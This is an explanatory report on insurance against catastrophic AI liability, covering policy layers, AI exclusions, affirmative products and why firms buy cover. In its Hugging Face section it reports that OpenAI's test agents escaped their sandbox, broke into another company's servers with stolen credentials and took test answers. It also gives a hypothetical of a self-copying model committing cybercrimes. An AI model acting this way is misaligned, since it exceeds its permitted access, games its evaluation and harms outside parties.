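# Liability insurance for catastrophic AI harms: demand, underwriting and pricing

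## How liability insurance works and what a catastrophic AI claim would be

Liability insurance pays the damages and legal costs that a policyholder owes to others. Drivers, surgeons and factory owners buy it because a single accident or mistake can leave them owing more than they have. It also matters to the people they harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims, the people whom courts compensate for wrongful harm.

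Companies that work with AI now face liability claims. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains an AI model. A deployer uses the model in its business or builds a product on it. Either can cause damage, but the hard case for insurers is a developer whose model causes losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Whether developers want insurance against such losses, and whether anyone will sell it at a price they would pay, depends partly on how insurance contracts work and what the law would make a developer pay for.

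Trout has a commercial interest in how much insurance AI companies buy, because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He says the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the 2025 article, and AIUC did not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has three more authors from AIUC, as well as some from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. Their account of what policies contain is fairly standard, but if AI companies bought much more insurance, as they argue is needed, the market for these firms would grow.

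### What a policy pays

The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year, and in return the insurer pays for covered claims. The policyholder bears the first part of a loss, called the retention or deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Policies commonly have one limit for each claim and a higher one for the whole policy period.

How much an insurer owes can depend on what counts as one claim. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim whose data breach affects 100,000 customers, who then file 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50 because they come from a single occurrence. Thousands of people hurt by one faulty AI model could similarly have to share one limit.

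A company that wants a very large limit rarely gets it from one insurer. Its broker instead builds a programme out of layers, each a slice of cover that pays only for losses between two stated amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer keeps a retention of $10 million and buys three layers above it, $140 million of cover in all. Two losses, legal costs included, would pass through the programme like this:

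| Part of the loss | Who carries it | Share of a $60 million loss | Share of a $180 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | Developer (retention) | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 million to $50 million | Insurer A | $40 million | $40 million |
| $50 million to $100 million | Insurer B | $10 million | $50 million |
| $100 million to $150 million | Insurer C | nothing | $50 million |
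| Above $150 million | Developer | nothing | $30 million |

On the larger loss, the developer still pays $40 million, made up of the retention and everything above the top layer. Insurer C pays nothing until the loss passes $100 million, so it charges less for each dollar of limit than Insurer A, whose layer any serious claim will reach. If A charges $2 million for its layer and C charges $1 million, their rates on line (the premium divided by the limit) are 5 per cent and 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, C needs fifty years of premiums to pay for one full loss. It is very hard to know whether one full loss in fifty years is too pessimistic or far too optimistic an estimate for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

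Insurer C may also not want to risk $50 million on one company. It can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer takes half the layer in exchange for half the premium, C pays the developer $50 million after the larger loss and collects $25 million from the reinsurer. The developer deals only with C. But if reinsurers are reluctant to cover AI risk, C will offer a smaller layer or none. That reduces the market's capacity, which is the total cover that insurers and reinsurers are willing to sell for a risk.

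Exclusions remove some losses from coverage. Trout thinks it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. That list includes some of the AI disasters people fear most, such as an attack on a power grid. Insurers also refuse to pay for harm that the policyholder intended. This exclusion generally depends on the company's intent, even if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) sets out to break into a computer.

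Some insurers have begun to exclude AI by name. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, any protection it gives is called silent cover. The insurer and policyholder may end up in court over whether that cover exists, and Trout notes that judges tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Affirmative cover explicitly promises to pay for AI losses.

### The policies an AI company usually holds

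Commercial general liability insurance pays when the policyholder's business injures someone or damages physical property. For an AI developer, such claims would mostly involve a model inside a physical product, such as a robot that hits a warehouse worker. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) pays when a client loses money because a technology product or service failed. Trout's examples are an agent that gives wrong information, writes a bug into a client's code or makes a financial transaction in breach of contract. Some tech E&O policies also cover intellectual property infringement.

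Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and computer intrusions, usually covering both the policyholder's own costs and claims by people whose data leaked. Trout thinks a few cyber policies might also pay if a negligently built AI agent opened a security hole or made a breach worse. Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) pays when shareholders, regulators or others sue the people who run the company over how they ran it. After an AI disaster, the typical D&O claimants would be shareholders suing over the fall in the share price, while direct victims would seek compensation through the other three policies.

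General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the lawsuit comes. The other three types usually cover claims made during the policy year, so a developer that lets one lapse can lose protection for mistakes it has already made.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues distinguish all such liability cover from first-party cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or operations. Cyber policies often include some of both. A computer break-in at a company that has no contract with the policyholder, causing no injury or physical damage, fits none of these policies well. Cyber insurance comes closest, but it is usually written for policyholders who are victims of an intrusion or who carelessly allowed one on their own systems.

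### Customers and outsiders, routine and catastrophic

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and how much. He calls harm to customers a product accident and harm to anyone else a non-product accident, and he separates small, frequent losses from rare ones above $100 million. A catastrophic loss, in the sense that matters for the largest insurance layers, is likewise one of at least $100 million from one event or one linked series of events. His AI examples fill the four boxes:

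| | Harm to a customer | Harm to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A consumer follows faulty advice from a model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Catastrophic | A firm uses another company's coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

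He leaves out disasters that are both large and frequent. An industry that caused them would probably soon lose its investors and most of its activity, unless engineers found a fix.

Customers have ways to protect themselves that outsiders lack. A business that buys a coding agent can test it, switch to a rival, or negotiate who pays when it fails, though software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes. The owner of a server that a runaway model attacks never chose the model or signed a contract, and can only sue. The distinction is less clear in practice, because one bug can hurt both groups. If the buggy platform belonged to an airline, the airline would be the developer's customer and its stranded passengers would be outsiders.

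### When a developer would owe damages

A liability insurer covers the cost of a legal defence, but otherwise it owes money only if its policyholder does. Under current US law, a victim of an AI accident can seek damages in three main ways.

Negligence requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a harm the developer should have foreseen. Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness, but courts are still working out when software counts as a product. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers work such as blasting, which is highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Whoever does the work pays for the damage, however careful they were. Some legal scholars would put training the most advanced AI models in the same class, but it is far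 from clear that courts would agree.

State governments are already using some of these theories. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, seeking damages and penalties on ten counts that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. By November, at least eight states had sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those suits mostly concern people who used the product.

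A very large loss may not lead to a very large judgment, so insurers have to guess how courts will rule as well as how the technology will behave. In most states, someone who has lost only money, without injury or property damage, usually cannot recover it from a careless stranger. That rule would matter a great deal after an outage that idled thousands of businesses. Causation is another obstacle. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because victims would struggle to attribute the damage to any one developer.

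California has put a definition of catastrophic AI risk into law, though for a different purpose. SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, obliges large developers to publish how they manage such risks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and sets civil penalties for violations. It leaves victims' damages to the ordinary law. In the text at AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

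- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, whether tangible or intangible.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
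- evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

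A loss can therefore be catastrophic for an insurer without meeting California's definition. A $300 million property loss could exhaust every layer in the example above and still fall well below the statute's property threshold. If the coding agent brought down a core platform, the loss would probably fall outside the definition whatever its size, because an accidental bug is neither an attack nor an escape.

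### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models had no direct internet access, only a proxy server for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, worked their way to a machine with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and took solutions from its production database. They used stolen credentials, among other methods. KQED noted that OpenAI's instructions to hack did not include breaking into another company's servers.

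Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, when it did not yet know whose model had attacked it. The disclosure reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events.

Neither company's statement gives a figure for Hugging Face's losses. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate the incident, but liability insurance does not cover OpenAI's own costs. The break-in is close in kind to Trout's example, published the year before, of a catastrophe for outsiders, in which a model being tested gets loose on other people's servers. However, neither disclosure points to losses anywhere near $100 million, let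 alone the $1 billion in SB 53.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

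OpenAI said in its July statement that its own security team found the anomalous activity, but the California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the loss of control days later, from Hugging Face. The two sides also differ over how surprising the attack was. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. In a negligence case, a large payout could depend on whether the attack was foreseeable.

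California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which includes misleading statements about safety, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which describes both claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

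The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The complaint's title does not mention damages, which are what liability insurance mainly covers. California's Insurance Code also forbids insurers to cover penalties or restitution in an unfair-competition suit brought by the Attorney General, so OpenAI would have to pay these itself for that half of the case.

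## What AI developers are covered for in 2026

Insurers are generally free to cover what a developer owes after an AI accident, except for penalties. It is often unclear whether a policy provides this cover, because insurers wrote most of their standard policies before businesses used generative AI (models that produce content such as text, images and code). The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk insurers carry comes from silent cover, which means policies that neither explicitly cover AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026.

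### How the wording decides a claim

A developer buys several policies, so one can provide silent cover for AI losses, another can exclude them, and a third can cover them explicitly (affirmative cover).

Suppose a developer's chatbot gives a homeowner wrong instructions for installing a water heater. The house floods, and the homeowner sues the developer for $200,000. (AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a similar example that the insurer HSB uses to explain its own AI policy.) The developer claims on its general liability policy, which covers the damage only if it was accidental.

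If the policy doesn't mention AI, an insurer that wants to refuse the claim has to rely on older wording. It could argue that the flood was no accident because the developer released the chatbot on purpose, or that advice on plumbing is a professional service, which the policy may exclude. National Law Review lists both among the arguments insurers may use against AI claims. The first looks weak here because the developer didn't mean to flood a house, but the developer might have to sue its insurer to establish that.

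Now suppose the policy excludes property damage "arising out of" generative AI. US courts often read that phrase broadly, so the exclusion can apply even if the chatbot was only one cause of the flood. The insurer refuses to cover the claim, and the developer pays the $200,000 and its own lawyers. The developer would have a better case against the insurer if the homeowner also complained about something unrelated to AI, such as bad advice from the developer's telephone staff. An insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any claim in it might be covered, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, which argues the policyholder's side.

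Small differences in an exclusion's wording can matter a lot to a developer. The law firm Haynes Boone reproduces a very broad one that bars claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but only where the AI is used "by the insured", meaning the policyholder. A developer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because the homeowner was using the chatbot.

If the developer has affirmative cover for damage caused by AI-written instructions, the insurer pays, subject to the retention and limit. But some affirmative policies cover only a model that the policyholder has declared to the insurer, and only for its declared purpose, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If the developer declared its March model and the homeowner was using the June one, the insurer would owe nothing. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder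 cannot explain. On a strict reading, that could exclude every large language model.

### The move to exclusions

Most US insurers do not write their general liability policies from scratch. They use forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The three main versions would treat the flooded house differently from a chatbot that defames someone:

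| Form | What it removes | Flooded house | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from a general liability policy | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, from a general liability policy | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from a separate policy for products and finished work | Excluded | Outside this policy anyway |

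Insurers use "personal and advertising injury" to mean a group of mostly non-physical wrongs, including defamation and some invasions of privacy. Several families have sued developers over suicides they blame on chatbots. Those are bodily injury claims, so CG 40 47 would remove cover for them and CG 40 48 would not.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. Trout and colleagues object that this groups a program that answers a question with an agent that plans and acts for hours. The definition probably applies to everything an AI developer sells. Verisk told the Wall Street Journal that it is considering further exclusions, including one for agents.

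The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It bars claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, as well as claims over what the company said about AI. The definition of AI is so wide that, according to Policyholder Pulse, it could include software that companies used long before ChatGPT. An errors and omissions policy with this clause would give a model developer almost no cover. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes the cover a policy promises, and an AI developer would be unusually well placed to make that argument. An insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) in July knew of no leading case on how courts will read the new exclusions.

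AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American were among the first large insurers to ask state regulators for permission to exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April 2026. Insurers that receive permission can still choose not to use the exclusions. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them, and a spokesman later said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, as many insurers do.

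The number people usually quote for the spread of these exclusions is 2,369, which comes from Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Hunton gives 2,369 as the number filed, which omits the distinction between filed and in force.

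Neither number is a count of policies. An insurer that files one form in twenty states could account for twenty records, and it might then attach the form to thousands of policies or to none. The count also leaves out most of the non-admitted market, where insurers can use wording that state regulators have not approved. Very large and unusual risks often end up in that market, so a leading AI developer's policies may well be missing from the count.

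Insurers seem to be making only modest use of the ISO forms so far. Hunton describes the rollout as limited, and a Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some insurers may hold back for fear of losing customers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to call AI exclusions a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed one. Marsh negotiates for buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it controls enough business for insurers to care.

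Instead of excluding AI losses entirely, insurers can cap them at a small part of the policy's full limit, which is called a sub-limit. A hypothetical developer with $100 million of errors and omissions cover and a $5 million AI sub-limit would have only $5 million of cover for nearly everything it does.

An exclusion added in 2026 also does not change earlier policies. General liability policies usually apply according to when the injury occurred, so if a family sued this year over a death in 2024, the relevant policy would be the developer's 2024 policy. The developer could cite the new exclusion as evidence that the old policy covered AI, arguing that the insurer would not otherwise have needed to add it.

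### Older exclusions and the largest losses

The old exclusions may matter more than the new ones for a catastrophic loss. The exclusions that Trout considers near-certain, for war, nuclear harm and infrastructure failure, all remove losses that can be too large or too widespread for an insurer to cover alongside its ordinary business. Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers added their exclusions for state attacks and infrastructure "often through bitter experience".

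These clauses can apply to AI harms without mentioning AI. If a foreign government used a developer's model to shut down a power grid, an insurer could cite both the war and the infrastructure exclusions. If an AI agent escaped from a test and brought down the same grid with no government involved, the war exclusion would probably not apply, but the infrastructure exclusion might, because it usually depends on what failed and not on who caused it. The nuclear exclusion would apply to a radiological weapon built with a model's help. Together, these exclusions leave uncovered much of what California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic risk, although a large cyberattack by criminals, for example on a chain of hospitals, could still be covered.

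Other gaps come from the way insurers divide risks between policies. Errors and omissions policies often exclude bodily injury because general liability is supposed to cover it. If the general liability insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion, a developer sued over a death may not be covered by either policy.

CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight ordinary types of policy. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. The many exclusions probably owe more to how insurers already divide risks among policies than to a withdrawal from AI. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't normally cover patent infringement. The table shows that cover for injury and property damage from AI defects is still available under general and product liability policies.

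An exclusion in the first layer of a programme can also apply in the layers above, because insurers in the higher layers usually adopt the first layer's wording, with some changes. A developer might therefore buy $300 million of cover from a dozen insurers and have none of it for a particular disaster because of one clause in the first layer.

### What is on sale

The market for affirmative cover is small and mostly new. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) lists 14 affirmative products. The table below shows five of them, with details from AI Central and the Wall Street Journal, plus a product from the insurer Corgi (2026).

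| Product | Limit | What the insurer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Up to $50 million | A model performs worse than its seller guaranteed to customers |
| AIUC | $50 million | Failures of AI agents; tied to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard |
| Armilla | $25 million | Liability for model errors, including false output |
| Testudo | No figure listed | Several kinds of AI liability, including false output |
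| HSB, for small businesses | No figure listed | Injury by AI-controlled machines, damage from AI-written instructions, advertising injury |
| Corgi, added to tech E&O | No figure listed | Perils the buyer selects, such as biased algorithms, harmful content, attacks on models or failures of autonomous systems |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, much longer than the other products have existed. Of these products, aiSure is the least like ordinary liability insurance. The seller of a model guarantees customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re insures that guarantee. This is useful to a company that sells fraud-detection software with a measurable error rate. It would do little for a third party whose servers an escaped agent had attacked, because the developer never guaranteed that person anything.

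Insurers will not necessarily pay for everything advertised as covered. Leung and colleagues checked 55 AI threats against 26 products, policy types and exclusions, and coded each pair as covered, silent, excluded or unaddressed. Of the 461 pairs where they found any position, they coded 53 per cent as covered. But they marked a threat as covered if the seller's public material named it, even in a marketing phrase such as "covers AI hallucination". They treat the result as an upper bound and expect a count based on actual contracts to be substantially lower. They also found no public product that covers the combined losses when one widely used model fails at many businesses at once. The risk of such losses is a large part of why insurers are nervous about the biggest developers.

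These limits are small compared with the losses defined as catastrophic. A $50 million policy would pay at most half of a $100 million loss and 5 per cent of a $1 billion one. A developer might combine several policies, but they do not all cover the same failures, and some sellers rely on the same insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist risks. Trout and colleagues say current limits are too low by a factor of 10 to 100 for the largest businesses that deploy AI, and that the products are expensive and often narrow in coverage. They think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, and AIUC would be among the firms selling policies with those limits.

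Developers also limit their need for insurance by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, CSIS reports, and Anthropic's are comparable. A customer that pays $2 million a year and loses $300 million through a faulty agent could recover at most $2 million. Intellectual property is an exception, as the big developers agree to protect customers against infringement claims. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, so the most valuable catastrophe cover for a developer would be for harm to them, which an aiSure-style guarantee does not cover.

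### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

The best public figure for a leading developer's cover dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, bought through Aon. This is six times the largest limit in the table, so several insurers probably share it in layers. OpenAI may have bought more since, or insurers may have become less willing to cover it after the Hugging Face break-in.

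*OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, The Decoder's summary of the same report, says OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by then. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly looked at forming a captive, an insurer that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Neither step brings in money from outside. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over the books it used to train its models. If OpenAI had faced the same bill and its insurers had agreed to pay the full $300 million, that would have covered a fifth of it.

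Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing became public in October 2026. In the section on risks to investors, the company warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It adds that it may be unable to get cover for certain AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", and could face large uninsured losses (quoted in National Law Review).

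Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence of a shortage than it sounds. Companies that sell shares to the public list every serious risk their lawyers can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic warns of what may happen, but it does not say that insurers refused a particular limit it asked for, or how much cover it has. Still, few companies would tell investors that the insurance industry might be too small to cover one of their accidents, and an investor can reasonably conclude that shareholders would bear most of such a loss.

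AI developers could bear quite large losses themselves. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the filing figures quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $50 million policy would be worth less than a thousandth of that total.

### Would developers buy billions?

George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo sells AI liability insurance and needs to persuade investors and insurers that there is demand for it, so he has a commercial interest in making this claim.

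Most of the other people who describe a shortage also stand to gain from a bigger market. Rune Kvist, who describes gaps in the safety net around the two companies' planned share sales, co-founded AIUC. Nick Studer, who says there is "too little capacity", runs Marsh's insurance brokerage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's broker, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for model providers. A broker's commission is usually a share of the premium, but brokers also know what their clients ask for and what insurers offer, so I would not dismiss them.

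There is less evidence from buyers. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 per cent said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. But their answers did not commit them to buying anything, and most of their companies use AI rather than develop it. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds a mismatch between how fast businesses are adopting AI and what insurers offer. RAND does not sell insurance, but the businesses it describes are also mainly users of AI.

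The best evidence of developers' demand is probably that OpenAI bought $300 million of cover and, according to the Financial Times, began to consider paying claims from investors' money after insurers refused to provide comprehensive cover. This suggests that OpenAI wanted more cover than it got, but it does not show that OpenAI would have paid for billions, because that depends on the price, and Lewin-Smith did not name one. At a 2 per cent rate on line, as for the top layer in the earlier example, $5 billion of cover would cost $100 million a year. At 10 per cent it would cost $500 million, and a developer with more than $100 billion in the bank might choose not to buy it.

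## Why a company would buy insurance at all

Few economists would find it strange if a rich developer turned down insurance at that price. They have had more trouble explaining why large companies buy insurance at all. A homeowner pays a premium above her expected loss because losing her house would ruin her. A shareholder with small stakes in several hundred companies has no such reason to want each of them insured, because when one has a terrible year, most of the others do not.

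### The case against buying

Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion in damages, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer offers to take the whole risk for $160 million a year. The extra $60 million, called the loading, covers the insurer's expenses and profit and pays investors for the money it must hold against a bad year. The policy therefore costs the developer's shareholders $60 million a year on average, and in return it only removes a risk that they had already spread by investing in other companies too.

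Main (1982), in *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations*, works through this argument with the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of how investors price risk. In the model, investors want no reward for bearing a risk that affects one company alone, because such risks average out across a portfolio. They do want a reward for bearing risks that move with the whole economy. Write E for the expected loss, C for that reward, and λ for the loading as a fraction of E:

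- removing the risk adds E + C to the company's value;
- the premium is (1 + λ)E + C;
- buying the policy therefore changes the company's value by −λE.

In the example, λ is 0.6 and E is $100 million, so the loss is $60 million. C cancels out because the insurer's own investors want the same reward. This matters for AI because a disaster that ruined one developer might also lower the share prices of all the others. Neither shareholders nor the insurer's owners could fully avoid such a loss by spreading their investments, so the insurer's owners would charge for bearing it.

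The reasoning goes back to a theorem that Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller developed in the 1950s. As *A Framework for Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) explains it, a company creates value by making good investments, and the way it finances them only divides that value among its investors. An insurance policy is also a financial contract, and David Mayers and Clifford Smith applied the idea to insurance in *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance* (1982). According to Seigfreid's synopsis, they argued that fear of risk cannot explain why a widely owned company insures, because its shareholders and bondholders can diversify.

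The argument needs several assumptions:

- Shareholders hold diversified portfolios, and no single risk is large compared with the whole market.
- The company can always raise money at a fair price, even the week after a disaster.
- Bankruptcy costs nothing, because creditors take over a business that runs as it did before.
- The company's expected tax bill is the same with or without insurance.
- The insurer only moves money, and is no better than the company at handling claims or preventing accidents.
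- Managers act purely for shareholders, and outsiders know as much about the company as insiders do.

Large companies do not act as if all of this were true. In one of Main's surveys of the 500 largest US industrial corporations, 55 per cent of the 189 that replied said they insured more than three-quarters of their insurable risks.

### When a loss costs more than the damages

The argument fails if a loss causes further losses that an insurance payment would have prevented. Stulz's *Risk, the Limits of Financial Risk Management, and Corporate Resilience* (2024) restates a principle he first published with Smith in 1985: reducing a company's risk benefits even diversified shareholders if bad outcomes have deadweight costs, meaning costs that destroy value.

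Suppose the $10 billion claim would also cost the developer $8 billion in financial distress and abandoned investment. Going uninsured now has an expected cost of 1 per cent of $18 billion, or $180 million a year, so shareholders gain $20 million by paying the $160 million premium.

In general, a policy is worth buying if the further losses it prevents are a larger fraction of the insured loss than the loading is of the expected loss. Here the loading is 60 per cent of the expected loss, so the policy must prevent further losses of more than 60 per cent of the insured loss, or $6 billion. If the insurer doubled its price to $320 million, the policy would have to prevent more than $22 billion.

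Stulz compares risk management to fire sprinklers. If a factory has a 5 per cent chance of a fire, and sprinklers costing $5 million would cut the damage from $1 billion to $100 million, installing them adds $40 million to the company's value. Shareholders couldn't get that gain by diversifying. But sprinklers stop the fire from spreading, while insurance can only prevent the harm that comes from being short of money. The case for insurance therefore depends largely on what the $8 billion consists of.

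Insurance could spare a company some of the costs of financial distress. Main gives two reasons why lenders may refuse to lend to a company that has just had a huge loss, or charge it unusually high rates. The company may go bankrupt, which is expensive in itself, and its shareholders will want to take risks to keep it alive while its lenders want their money back. The direct costs of bankruptcy are probably the smaller problem, since a study of US railroads found that these costs rise less than proportionally with company size. Losing customers could cost more. Stulz's example is a manufacturer whose buyers stop trusting its warranties. A bank that runs its systems on one developer's model might similarly switch to a rival if it doubted that the developer would stay in business.

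Insurance would reassure the bank about the developer's finances, but not about its model. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring an AI insurance start-up before dropping the idea, interviewed 20 potential customers. Many said compensation would not make up for an AI failure because the real damage would be to their reputation. If half of the $8 billion came from customers who left because the model had caused a disaster, the policy would save only 1 per cent of $14 billion, or $140 million, so the developer should refuse to pay $160 million for it.

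### Investment after a loss

A company in debt may also fail to repair damage that is worth repairing. Mayers and Smith analysed this underinvestment problem in 1987, and *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings* (2023) sets out the mathematics. Suppose a company owes its lenders $25 billion. After a fire, its business is worth $15 billion unrepaired, or $30 billion after repairs that cost $8 billion. The repairs are worthwhile because they add $15 billion in value. But shareholders who put in the $8 billion would own only $5 billion after the lenders were repaid, so they let the company default, and the lenders are left with a business worth $15 billion.

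If an insurer pays for the repairs, they go ahead. Lenders who foresee the problem will charge a higher interest rate from the start, so a company can borrow more cheaply if it commits to staying insured. Garven and MacMinn's *The Underinvestment Problem, Bond Covenants and Insurance* points out that the earlier models did not specify what would guarantee the later investment. A covenant could do so, by making it a condition of the loan contract that the company keeps its cover.

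Unpaid damages from an AI accident are a debt, so they can make it harder for a developer to fund new investment even if the accident does not damage its data centres. A developer that owed $20 billion to the victims of an accident would struggle to raise $5 billion for a new model, since part of any profit from the model would go to the victims instead of the investors who funded it.

Froot and colleagues make an argument that applies even to companies without heavy debts. They start from the fact that outside money usually costs a company more than its own. Investors cannot easily tell what a company is worth, and they suspect it of selling shares when the price is too high, so its share price typically falls by about 3 per cent when it issues new ones. Lenders become more cautious as a company's debts grow. Companies therefore invest less when their own cash runs short. One study cited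 by Froot and colleagues found that capital spending fell by about 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow.

Their example is an invented drug company, Omega, which wants to spend $200 million on research and will use only its own cash. Depending on exchange rates, it will have $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, each equally likely. Spending $200 million would create $90 million of value after costs, but spending $100 million would create only $60 million. If Omega fixes its exchange rate in advance, it always has $200 million and avoids a one-in-three chance of losing $30 million of value, so it gains $10 million on average.

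Unlike Omega's hedge, which costs nothing on average, insurance has a loading. A $100 million cash shortage costs Omega $30 million of value, or 30 per cent of the shortage. If the AI developer lost value at the same rate, a $10 billion claim would cost it another $3 billion, and the expected cost of going uninsured would be $130 million, still less than the $160 million premium. Costly outside finance would justify a 60 per cent loading only if the developer lost about twice as much value from forgone projects as Omega for each dollar of missing cash.

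The original technical paper, Froot, Scharfstein and Stein's *Risk Management* (1992), adds that a company's hedging should depend on how a shock changes its investment opportunities and its access to finance. An AI disaster could either reduce or increase a developer's need for an insurance payout. If governments responded by stopping the training of larger models, the developer would have less to invest in and would need the payout less. If its rivals could keep building while investors refused to fund it, a payout of a few billion dollars could determine whether it was able to keep competing.

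### Taxes and services

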